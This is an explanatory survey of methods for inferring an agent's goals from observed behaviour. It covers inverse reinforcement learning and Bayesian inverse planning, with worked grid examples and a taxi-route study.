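# Inferring other agents' intentions from observed behaviour: the main approaches and their limits

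## The observer's problem: actions are visible, goals are not

In intention inference, an observer sees some of an actor's behaviour and tries to work out the goal behind it. Either may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. Several fields study this task under different names. Researchers in automated planning call it goal recognition, and *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) lists plan recognition and intention recognition as common alternatives. Psychologists treat it as part of theory of mind, the capacity to attribute mental states to others. Machine learning researchers study it as inverse reinforcement learning, and economists have long estimated people's preferences from their choices over time. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the work in economics and machine learning started independently and arrived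 at similar mathematics.

An observer may want to know an actor's goal in order to predict, help, compete with or imitate that actor. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, mention tutoring systems that reason about a student's misconceptions, vehicles that anticipate other vehicles, and security systems that reason about adversaries. In principle, an observer could do some of this without inferring goals, by recording what the actor does in each situation and expecting the same again, but this works only until the situation changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past behaviour alone is a poor guide to what a tax cut would do. Economists instead estimated car buyers' preferences and computed how buyers with those preferences would respond to other tax rates.

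Psychologists disagree about whether six-month-old infants attribute goals to people or only expect them to repeat their habits. Infants of that age expect a human hand to reach again for the same object, but they don't expect this of a claw-shaped garden tool. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, count this finding as evidence that infants see the reach as directed at a goal. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, prefer the simpler explanation that infants need only know that people move by themselves and tend to repeat their actions. In their view, an observer who understands goals also understands that the actor will keep trying after a failure, and so can predict what the actor will do in at least some situations that are new to both of them.

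### Goals, intentions and plans

A goal is a state of the world that the actor is trying to bring about, such as a box standing open. Tomasello and colleagues, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, use "intention" for a plan that an agent has chosen and committed itself to in pursuit of a goal. A child who wants the box open has an intention once she settles on fetching the key from the drawer, and that intention includes both the goal and the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) makes the same point about commitment, that intending something is more than wanting it most. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned this into a formal theory by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Commitment is useful to an observer because, when an actor sticks to its plan, its earlier steps are evidence about its later ones.

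An action can also serve several goals at once, each a means to the next. The child walks to the drawer to get the key, she wants the key to open the box, and she may want the box open to get the birthday present inside. The question "what is the actor's goal?" therefore has several correct answers, and an observer has to choose a level. Sometimes the action is itself part of the goal. Tomasello and colleagues imagine a child approaching a box with new scissors, and suggest testing what she wants by opening the box before she gets there. She will be pleased if she only wanted it open, but not if she wanted to cut it open herself.

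Recognising an action is different from recognising its purpose. Someone who hands over an object may be giving it, lending it, selling it or getting rid of it. Albrecht and Stone use the term "activity recognition" for identifying actions from raw sensor data and changes in the world. They leave it out of their survey and assume that the observer has some way of doing it, as does most work on goals. Under that assumption, observations are either actions or changes of state, as *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) describes them. When actions have predictable effects, the two give much the same information. For example, if someone was in the hall and is now in the kitchen, the observer can infer that they walked through the door.

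Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues (2024) state the standard problem formally in *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition*. The observer has a model of the environment, the initial state, a set of possible goals and a sequence of observations. One of these goals is the actor's true goal, but the observer does not know which. In the most common version, keyhole recognition, the actor is unaware of the observer, so the observer can ignore the possibility that the actor is helping or obstructing the inference.

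### Two steps on a grid

A very small example is enough to compare the methods. An actor starts at (0,0) on a grid with no obstacles, where (x,y) means x cells to the right and y cells up. It can move one cell right, left, up or down, and each step carries a penalty of 1 until it reaches its goal. The two candidate goals are A, at (4,0) on the bottom row, and B, at (4,4). The observer sees the actor move right, then up.

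| Actor's position | Steps still needed to reach A | Steps still needed to reach B |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), at the start | 4 | 8 |
| (1,0), after moving right | 3 | 7 |
| (1,1), after moving up | 4 | 6 |

The move right brings both goals one step nearer, so an efficient actor might make it on the way to either. It is slightly stronger evidence for A, because an actor bound for A has only one efficient first move, while an actor bound for B could just as well have started by going up. Ramírez and Geffner (2010) describe a similar case in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, in which an agent's first move is upwards and three goals all lie above it. The probability of the goal directly overhead rises most, because an agent heading there is more likely to start by moving up, but the other two goals remain possible.

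The move up is much stronger evidence of the actor's goal. It continues an efficient route to B but takes the actor away from A. An actor that wanted A would have to come back down, walking six steps in all instead of four. Most people would now guess B, but they would not be certain, since the actor may be careless or have a reason for the detour that the observer cannot see.

### A model of how the actor chooses

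To turn that guess into a calculation, the observer needs an account of how goals produce actions. The usual starting point is the Markov decision process, which describes a situation where an agent acts repeatedly. It has a set of states s (on the grid, the positions), a set of actions a, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. These probabilities are called the dynamics of the environment. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward function r(s, a) gives the value to the agent of each action in each state, with negative values for actions that are bad for it. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

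A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. It describes behaviour, whereas the reward function describes what the behaviour is for. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onward:

Vπ(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

The best achievable value, V(s), satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

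V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. With no discounting (γ = 1), the value of a grid position is minus the number of steps left, so V rises as the actor nears its goal. For an actor at (1,0) that wants A, moving right has value −3 and moving up has value −5. Everywhere on the grid, a step towards the goal is worth exactly 2 more than a step away from it, because it leaves the actor two steps closer than the step away would.

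In this framework, a goal is a special case of a reward function, one in which only reaching a particular set of states matters. A reward function can also express trade-offs, such as preferring A unless the path to it is muddy. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, suspect that even reward functions are too limited to describe human goals, intentions and desires.

An actor that always took the best action would be easy to model, but such actors are rare. Ramírez and Geffner had earlier proposed keeping only those goals for which the observed actions fit an optimal plan. In their 2010 paper, they show where this rule fails, using an agent that takes a slightly indirect route across a grid to its goal. No candidate goal has an optimal plan that fits the path, so the rule rejects all of them, including the correct one.

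The common remedy is the softmax choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions a′ and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value). The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the actor chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. On the grid, where the gap in value is 2, an actor with β = 1 is about seven times as likely to take a given step towards its goal as a given step away, and at β = 2 about 55 times. Since β multiplies the values, its size means something only relative to the units of reward. (Rawat and Rust use the letter β for the discount factor, as is common in economics.)

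Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this formula the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from two requirements on the actor's choices. Better actions must be more probable, and the ratio between the probabilities of two actions must depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of which other actions are available. With three or more actions, the probability ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c. Since the corresponding differences in value add, the function that converts differences into ratios must turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do this are exponentials.

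The derivation is weakest at its second requirement, which Pitis says fails when actions are similar or redundant. Suppose an actor is equally drawn to two rooms, each with one door. If the first room gains a second door and the doors count as separate actions, the formula raises the chance of entering that room from a half to two thirds, though the actor's wishes have not changed. Pitis also offers the derivation as a standard for how an agent should choose, so it is not evidence that people or animals do choose that way.

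The randomness in the softmax rule can represent the actor's mistakes. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, it instead represents the observer's ignorance. The actor chooses the best action given everything it knows, and looks erratic only because the observer sees less. The rule by itself also doesn't describe an actor that is still learning what it likes, so *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) keeps the rule but lets the actor's estimates of value change over time.

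The choice model runs from goals to actions, and the observer needs to go the other way. Bayes' rule does the reversal:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) P(G′)

P(G) is the prior, the probability the observer gives to goal G before seeing anything. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability that an actor with goal G would produce the observations O. Under the softmax model, it is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions. The denominator is the sum of P(O | G′)P(G′) over every candidate goal G′. P(G | O) is the posterior, the probability the observer gives to G after watching. A goal's probability rises when the observed actions are more likely under that goal than under its rivals.

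Baker and colleagues compare inferring goals from actions to vision, where the brain must recover a three-dimensional scene from a flat image that many scenes could have produced. Both problems are ill-posed, meaning the data alone do not determine the answer. The observer has to use something besides the data, and the main approaches differ in what that is.

### Five approaches and what they need

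Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. It doesn't require a list of goals, but its classic form requires the dynamics of the environment and usually a fair amount of observed behaviour.

Inverse planning applies Bayes' rule to a model of planning. The observer needs a model of how actions change the environment and a list of candidate goals with prior probabilities. It can then begin to infer the agent's goal after one or two actions. The need for a list limits the method outside the laboratory because, as *IntentVLM* (2026) points out, the set of possible human goals is in theory infinite.

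Another approach uses the observer's own skills to interpret what it sees. The observer has a set of modules, each a specialised predictor or controller for one situation or goal, and every module predicts the movement being observed. The module with the smallest error indicates what the actor is doing. This works only if the observer already has the relevant skills. If it has no module for the actor's goal, it will match that goal to the wrong module or to none.

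An observer can also use its own values and policy to infer an actor's goal, by asking what it would be trying to do if it moved the same way. To do this, it needs its own experience of similar situations and a way to put itself in the actor's place.

The remaining approach trains a general recogniser on many examples of agents and their behaviour, so nobody has to write down the dynamics. However, Amado and colleagues note that such systems often need a large amount of training data or a simulator to generate it. A recent variant uses large language models. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the general knowledge these models gained in training can replace examples of the task at hand.

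These approaches differ on four questions, all of which arise even on the grid. The first is whether behaviour determines a goal at all, since an actor that walks right and then up may want B, may want some cell on the way to B, or may just enjoy walking. The second is how to handle style. Two actors bound for B may take different routes, one along the edge and the other zigzagging, and an observer can mistake the difference in manner for a difference in aim. The third is how to account for differences in viewpoint, since the observer may see a wall that the actor does not know about, or may have a body that moves in ways the actor's cannot. The fourth is what happens when the actor reacts to others or has something to hide. An actor that wants A and knows that someone is watching might go up to mislead the observer.

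## Recovering a reward function: inverse reinforcement learning

The computer scientist Stuart Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. The observer has to find the reward function that an actor is maximising, given a record of what the actor did in various circumstances, a record of what the actor could sense, and a model of the environment.

Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) gives the usual argument for this approach, which is that a reward function is the most compact, robust and transferable description of a task. A policy has to specify an action for every state and goes out of date when the environment changes, whereas the rewards carry over, as in the example of the Danish car tax. Sometimes the rewards are of interest in themselves. The paper mentions poker programs, which could play better against people by learning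 which hands their opponents favour.

The observer also doesn't need a list of goals. Suppose the cells (2,0) and (3,0) on the grid are muddy. An actor that moves right and then up may be going around the mud to reach A. An observer that considers only A and B, and assumes that every step carries the same penalty, will conclude that the actor is heading for B. A reward function with a separate number for mud can account for the detour. In most versions, though, the observer needs a list of features instead, and must include mud in it beforehand as something that might matter.

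Now suppose the observer knows the actor is going to A and has watched it make many trips. The wet route runs along the bottom row and takes 4 steps, 2 of them muddy. The dry route avoids the mud and takes 6 steps. The actor takes the dry route on three trips out of four. If every step carries a penalty of 1, the observer's task is to infer how much extra penalty this actor assigns to a muddy step.

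### Constraints from optimal behaviour

The first algorithms came from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). These algorithms assume that the actor always takes a best action. If so, it can never gain by taking another action once and then returning to its usual policy π.

To write this down, let r be the list of rewards for all the states, Pπ the table of transition probabilities when the actor follows π, and Pa the table when it takes action a everywhere. The value of each state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V = r + γPπV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γPπ)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The condition on the rewards is then

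(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹ r ≥ 0, for every action a

Each row compares the expected value of the next state under the observed action with that under a. There is one inequality for each state and each alternative action, so a grid of 25 cells with four actions produces 75. Amin and Singh (2016) emphasise in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that all of these inequalities are linear in r. The observer can compute every coefficient from the environment and the policy.

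A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities, and usually so do infinitely many other reward functions. Ng and Russell therefore add a preference among them and solve a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which fast standard methods exist:

maximise Σ (value of the observed action − value of the next-best action) − λ Σ |r(s)|

Both sums run over all states. The first term favours rewards that make the actor's choices clearly better than the alternatives. The second, weighted by a number λ that the observer chooses, favours rewards that are zero in most states. The program also needs a ceiling on the size of each reward, because otherwise scaling up all the rewards would increase the first term without limit.

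This version requires the transition probabilities and the actor's complete policy, including its choices in states the observer may never have seen it enter. Another algorithm in the same paper works from sampled paths and estimates the value of policies by averaging. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the original proposal was not very practical or efficient, but it was an important first step.

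The assumption of perfect choice gives an odd answer in the mud example. An actor that always chooses the best route will use both routes only if they are equally good. The wet route has a total penalty of 4 plus twice the extra penalty for mud, and the dry route has a total penalty of 6, so they are equal when the extra penalty for mud is exactly 1. The observer would infer the same value if the actor took the dry route one time in a hundred, so the method ignores how often the actor takes each route, which is the most informative part of the data.

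### Matching feature counts

Real environments have too many states to give each its own reward. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assume instead that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = θ·f(s), where f(s) lists the features of state s and θ their weights. A path's total reward then depends only on its feature counts. The mud example has two features, steps and muddy steps, and the actor averages 5.5 steps and 0.5 muddy steps per trip.

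Their algorithm looks for behaviour with the same averages:

1. Start with any policy and compute its average feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the actor does better than every policy found so far, by the largest possible margin.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat until the margin is negligible, then mix the policies so that their averages match the actor's.

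If two agents have the same average feature counts, they earn the same average reward whatever the weights are. An apprentice can therefore do as well as the actor without learning the actor's weights. Each round requires solving a full planning problem, which takes up most of the computation.

The guarantee is less useful to an observer who wants to know the actor's aims. In the mud example, the algorithm can collect one policy that always takes the wet route and one that always takes the dry route, mix them one to three, and stop. The mixture's averages match the actor's exactly, but the observer still doesn't know how much the actor dislikes mud. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out that one policy can be optimal for many reward functions, and that many mixtures of policies can produce the same feature counts. The method has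 no rule for choosing among those mixtures.

### A probability for every reward function

Ramachandran and Amir handle the ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single one. They start with a prior and update it with Bayes' rule, using the softmax choice model as the likelihood. The actor therefore no longer has to be infallible, and the observer doesn't need to see a complete policy.

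The prior expresses the observer's general knowledge. A prior that peaks at zero is suitable if most states probably don't matter. For an actor with a definite goal, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior with peaks at both ends of the range, so that most states have low rewards and a few have high ones. They also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their approach. When the policy is optimal and completely known, the algorithm returns the single most probable reward function under a prior that peaks sharply at zero. Its preference for sparse rewards is in effect a belief that most states don't matter to the actor.

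In the mud example, suppose the step cost and β are both 1. After four trips, three of them dry, an extra cost of 1.5 for mud makes the observed choices about 1.7 times as likely as an extra cost of 1 does, which is very weak evidence for the higher cost. After 40 trips in the same proportion, it makes them about 180 times as likely.

With many states, computing the posterior exactly is impractical, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their algorithm takes a random walk through possible reward functions. At each step it changes the current reward function slightly, updates the best policy if necessary, and accepts or rejects the new reward function according to its probability. With a uniform prior and suitably scaled rewards, the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of states. They recommend reporting the mean of the samples because the posterior often has several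 peaks, and the highest may not be representative.

Their experiments used randomly generated environments of 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect actor, one that had not finished learning and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's method, but the comparison somewhat favours their method because Ng and Russell assumed an actor that makes no mistakes.

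*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the standard approach is computationally demanding because it requires planning, to get from rewards to action values, at every sampling step, possibly thousands of times. The paper proposes sampling the action values instead and computing the rewards from them. This takes much less computation because the Bellman equation gives the rewards directly once the values are known.

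### The maximum entropy model

Ziebart and colleagues keep Abbeel and Ng's requirement that feature counts match, and add a rule for choosing among the distributions that satisfy it. They take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability over paths as evenly as the requirement allows. Any other choice would express a preference between paths that the data do not support. When actions have predictable effects, the result is

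P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ)

where f(path) is the path's feature counts and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and better paths are exponentially more probable.

In the mud example, the wet route has a reward of −4 − 2m, where m is the extra penalty for a muddy step, and the dry route has a reward of −6. Under the model, the odds of the dry route are therefore exp(2m − 2) to 1. The observed odds are 3 to 1, so 2m − 2 = ln 3, and m = (2 + ln 3)/2, or about 1.55. The penalty has to be greater than 1 because the actor prefers the dry route, but small enough that the actor still sometimes takes the wet one.

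With more features and more paths, the observer can't solve for the weights by hand and has to adjust them step by step. The direction of each adjustment is given by the gradient of the log-likelihood, which equals the observed feature counts minus the counts expected under the model.

| Extra cost of mud tried | Dry route's probability in the model | Expected muddy steps per trip | Observed (0.5) minus expected |
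|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1.76 | −1.26 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1.55 | 75% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.24 | +0.26 |

A negative number means the model's predicted paths cross mud more often than the actor's do, so mud should carry a larger penalty. When actions have predictable effects, the likelihood has a single peak, and small corrections of this kind lead to it.

Calculating the expected counts takes the most computation, since the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the paths by using an algorithm that works backwards from the end states. For each state and action, it adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that can follow. The probability of taking an action is its share of its state's total. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to compute how often the actor is expected to visit each state. The observer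 needs to know the dynamics, and every correction of the weights requires both passes. When actions have unpredictable effects, the method is approximate because it assumes that this randomness has little influence on the actor's behaviour.

#### Why the step cost had to come first

The figure of 1.55 depends on setting the penalty for a step at 1. If that penalty is c instead, the observed odds give 2m − 2c = ln 3, so m = c + 0.55. With no penalty for a step, the penalty for mud is 0.55, and with a step penalty of 10, it is 10.55. All these pairs predict that the agent takes the dry route three times in four. The dry route replaces two muddy steps with two additional steps, so the choice reveals only the difference between the two penalties.

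To work out both costs, an observer has to see the actor make different trade-offs, because more trips of the same kind won't help. Suppose the dry route grew to 8 steps and the actor then took each route half the time. Then 2m = 4c, which together with the earlier equation gives c = 0.55 and m = 1.10.

Setting c = 1 also assumes how erratic the actor is, because the path formula has no separate rationality parameter and so β is implicitly 1. If β is 2, the same behaviour implies that mud costs 1.27 extra, and if β is 0.5, it implies 2.10.

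#### Choosing between paths or between actions

The path formula differs from a softmax choice at each step. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road and split later. A driver who chooses action by action takes each first road half the time, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The path formula gives each route a third. In the action-by-action model, the best policy may also not be the most probable one, which Ziebart and colleagues consider a serious fault.

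The path model's estimates also depend on which paths the observer counts as separate. In the mud example, the actor could also go round the mud by moving up before its first step right. If the observer counts the two dry variants separately, its estimate for mud falls from 1.55 to 1.20, although the actor has done nothing different. The same difficulty arises in Pitis's example of the two doors, and the observer can't tell from the data alone which way of counting matches the actor's own view of its options.

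### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on what they believed was the largest problem of its kind at the time. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and they described each one by 22 features, such as its speed limit, number of lanes and the turns it involved. They discarded trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on 7,403. The models had to predict the route of each trip from its start and destination.

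| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax over actions | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning fits rewards so that the observed route scores higher than all others by a clear margin, and it works poorly when drivers are inconsistent. The maximum entropy model predicted routes best, but much of its success came from the road network, since assuming the fastest route already correctly predicted 72% of the distance. The features also left out the time of day and the weather. Prediction is an indirect test of the rewards, because different rewards can predict the same behaviour. In the mud example, a whole line of different costs predicts the actor's choices equally well.

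The research has since moved to much larger networks, and Barnes and colleagues published a version for Google Maps in 2024.

### Adversarial training with neural networks

Unlike a road map, a video of a robot arm provides neither the dynamics nor a sensible set of features, and nobody can run the backward pass over all possible camera images. Researchers therefore used a neural network to represent the reward, and replaced the exact calculation of expected behaviour with samples from a second network, a policy that learns by trial and error.

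Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two competing networks, a discriminator and a policy. The discriminator learns to distinguish the actor's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the actor's. If the policy starts by always taking the wet route, the discriminator learns to associate muddy steps with the policy, and the reward for mud falls. This is the same correction as in the table of mud costs, except that nobody had to name mud as a feature. When training succeeds completely, however, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two and gives every action the same score. The observer then has a policy that imitates the actor well, but has not recovered a reward function.

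Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine's adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2017) changes the discriminator so that a reward survives. Its estimate of the probability that a step came from the actor has the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

where π is the current policy and f is a learned function. Once the policy matches the actor, f settles at the logarithm of the actor's own action probabilities. That still mixes what the actor values with what the environment makes convenient, so they split f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The terms in h largely cancel along a path and can absorb the value of being well placed, which leaves g to represent the reward itself. Under fairly strict conditions, including predictable dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state, g is correct up to a constant. They tried it on a maze whose barrier moved after training, where a copied policy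 would have run into the wall.

Adversarial methods do not need an explicit model of the dynamics, but they must train the policy in the environment or a simulator, usually for a very large number of steps. Training two networks against each other is also often unstable. An observer that has seen only two moves by a stranger cannot carry out this training, so these methods suit imitation far better than quick guesses about intentions.

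### Reward compatibility and the cost of data

Recent theoretical work has concentrated on how much data an observer needs and how far it can relax its assumptions about the actor. For example, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) address the amount of data in *Reward Compatibility*, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that the actor's policy stays fixed.

Theorists have tried to handle ambiguity by estimating the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that would make the actor's behaviour optimal. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this is impractical in large environments. In the worst case, the observer must see the actor's choice in every state, because one unexpected choice in an unvisited state can change the whole set. This is true even in linear environments, where a short list of features determines both the rewards and the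 transition probabilities.

They propose measuring how badly a reward function fits, where the feasible set only accepts or rejects it. For a reward function r, let J*(r) be the best total reward that anyone could expect to earn, and J(r) the total that the actor's behaviour earns on average. The misfit is

C(r) = J*(r) − J(r)

In their example, a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One candidate reward function gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another gives the muffin 0, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, so the feasible set excludes both. The misfit is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second, which agrees with the intuition that the first is nearly right.

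The observer then sets a threshold and checks whether the misfit of any proposed reward function falls below it. The algorithm first explores the environment without using a reward function, to learn the dynamics. It then averages the proposed reward over the actor's recorded paths to estimate J, plans in the learned model to estimate J*, and takes the difference. To estimate every misfit to within ε, with a failure probability of at most δ, the algorithm needs at most the following amounts of data, ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors.

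| Environment | Observed paths of the actor | Paths of the observer's own exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Small, with a table of all states | H³SA log(1/δ) / ε² | H³SA (S + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| Linear in d features | H³d log(1/δ) / ε² | H⁵d (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² |

H is the number of steps in a path, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The main achievement is that the result for the linear case does not depend on the number of states. This requires a strong assumption. If the 22 road features from Pittsburgh also determined the transitions, any two roads with the same features would have to lead to the same places. Lazzati and colleagues also treat environments where only the rewards are linear. There the number of observed paths still depends on d alone, but the amount of exploration grows with the square of the number of states. An observer with a road map would not have to explore,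 so this may be the more useful result for problems like route choice.

The guarantees require many observations even for small problems. With a single proposed reward function, trips of six steps and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the formula in Lazzati and colleagues' proof requires about 1,260 observed trips for an error of at most 0.5 with a 5% risk of failure. Halving the permitted error quadruples that number. These are worst-case figures, and they leave experiments to later work, so it is not known how many fewer trips would be enough in practice.

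The misfit also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a low value is limited evidence that a reward function is right. Dividing every reward by 100 divides the misfit by 100 but leaves the actor's preferences between routes unchanged. A reward function close enough to zero will therefore pass any positive threshold. Lazzati and colleagues discuss using the ratio of J to J* instead, which is unaffected by scale but changes when the observer adds a constant to every reward.

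In the mud example, with a penalty of 1 per step, the misfit is 1.5 if mud carries no extra penalty, 0 if the extra penalty is 1 and 0.27 if it is 1.55. The measure favours rewards that make the actor indifferent between the routes, as Ng and Russell's constraints did. Lazzati and colleagues offer a version for imperfect actors, but the observer must specify in advance how imperfect the actor is. Adopting the best-fitting reward could also lead an agent to choose badly. If the extra penalty for mud is exactly 1, always taking the wet route is as good as any other policy, even though the actor avoids that route three times in four.

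Finally, the algorithm depends on the observer being able to explore the environment. If the actor never took a certain turning, recordings alone cannot show whether it was a shortcut or a dead end, however many there are. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the misfit is then impossible to estimate in general. They give a method for computing the best and worst values that the recordings allow, but it works only in environments small enough to list every state.

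## Inverting a model of planning: Bayesian goal recognition

In inverse planning, the observer already has a set of candidate goals and a model of planning, and only has to infer which goal the actor has. Two steps by a stranger can therefore be enough to tell which of a few destinations is most likely, though they are too little to estimate a reward function from. The observer gets a probability for each goal, and can act on these probabilities while still unsure and revise them after the next step.

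### The calculation on the grid

Suppose the actor moves right and then up, A and B are equally probable at the start, and β = 1. The grid continues in every direction, so all four moves are always available. For each goal, the observer scores each move as minus the length of the shortest path to that goal that begins with the move.

From (0,0), a path to A that begins with a move right takes 4 steps. The other three moves lead away from A, and paths that begin with them take 6. For B, paths that begin with right or up take 8 steps, and paths that begin with left or down take 10. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities:

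P(right | A) = e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + 3e⁻⁶) = 0.71

P(right | B) = e⁻⁸ / (2e⁻⁸ + 2e⁻¹⁰) = 0.44

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal. The equal priors cancel:

P(A | right) = 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.44) = 0.62

The actor is now at (1,0). A path to A takes 3 steps if it continues right and 5 if it begins with any other move. A path to B takes 7 steps if it begins with right or up, and 9 otherwise.

P(up | A) = e⁻⁵ / (e⁻³ + 3e⁻⁵) = 0.096

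P(up | B) = e⁻⁷ / (2e⁻⁷ + 2e⁻⁹) = 0.44

The probabilities after the first move, 0.62 and 0.38, serve as the priors for the second:

P(B | right, up) = (0.44 × 0.38) / (0.44 × 0.38 + 0.096 × 0.62) = 0.74

The observer can repeat this update after each move, storing only the latest probabilities. A second move up would raise the probability of B to 0.95, and a move down would lower it to 0.28. A move right would leave it at 0.74, because right is one of two efficient moves from (1,1) towards either goal.

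The observer can use the same numbers to predict what the actor will do next. Baker and colleagues compute a prediction for each goal and average the predictions, weighting each by its goal's probability. Here the average is 44% for right, 34% for up, 16% for down and 6% for left. The most probable next move, right, would give the observer no information about the goal. All these figures depend on the choice of β.

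### Using a planner to score the goals

The softmax calculation needs a value for every move in every state, for every goal. Computing these values is easy on a small grid but impractical for a delivery company, where a state has to record the position of every parcel and truck. Classical planners are programs that search for an efficient sequence of actions from a known starting state to a goal, when every action has a predictable effect. They can often solve such problems without listing all the states.

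Ramírez and Geffner found a way to use an ordinary planner for goal recognition. Their 2010 method no longer rejects a goal because the actor strays from an optimal plan, as their earlier rule did. It asks the planner for two plans per goal. One is the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O in the right order, at cost c(G, O). The other is the cheapest plan that does not, at cost c(G, not O). The difference between the costs determines the likelihood:

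Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

If complying with the observations costs the actor a lot extra, an actor with that goal would probably have done something else.

Planners have no built-in way to make a plan match observations, so Ramírez and Geffner change the planning problem instead. They give each observed action an extra effect that switches on a marker, but only if the previous observed action's marker is already on. A plan therefore ends with the last marker on exactly when it contains all the observed actions in order. The observer runs the planner twice, once to find a plan that reaches the goal with the last marker on and once to find a plan that reaches it with that marker off. Other actions may come between the observed ones, so the method still works if the observer has missed some of what the actor did.

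On the grid, the cheapest way to reach A after moving right and up takes 6 steps, and the cheapest way that avoids this sequence takes 4, so the difference is 2. For B both take 8 steps, since an actor could equally well go up the left side first and then across, and the difference is 0. With β = 1:

P(O | A) = 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.12

P(O | B) = 1 / (1 + e⁰) = 0.50

P(B | O) = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.12) = 0.81

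This is higher than the 0.74 from the softmax calculation, partly because the planner method considers only the best plan of each kind and ignores how many there are. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, their formula gives a 50% chance that the actor would produce those observations, when it should be 25%. The grid has 70 shortest paths to B, and 20 of them begin with right and then up. An actor choosing evenly among all 70 would make these two moves 29% of the time, but the formula gives 50%. The approximation is more accurate when one plan is much better than the rest.

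*Planning as Goal Recognition* counts plans instead. Its observer holds a weighted sample of possible plans, in which lower-cost plans can get larger weights. The likelihood of the observations given a goal is the share of that goal's total weight that belongs to plans beginning with them. This accounts for the number of plans, but a goal gets zero probability if none of its sampled plans begins with the observed actions. A small sample could therefore rule out the true goal because of one odd step, the problem Ramírez and Geffner set out to fix in 2010.

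### When the route does not matter

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, prove that the starting point and present position are usually enough to rank someone's possible destinations. An observer following someone through a building, for example, would not usually need to know the route taken between those two points.

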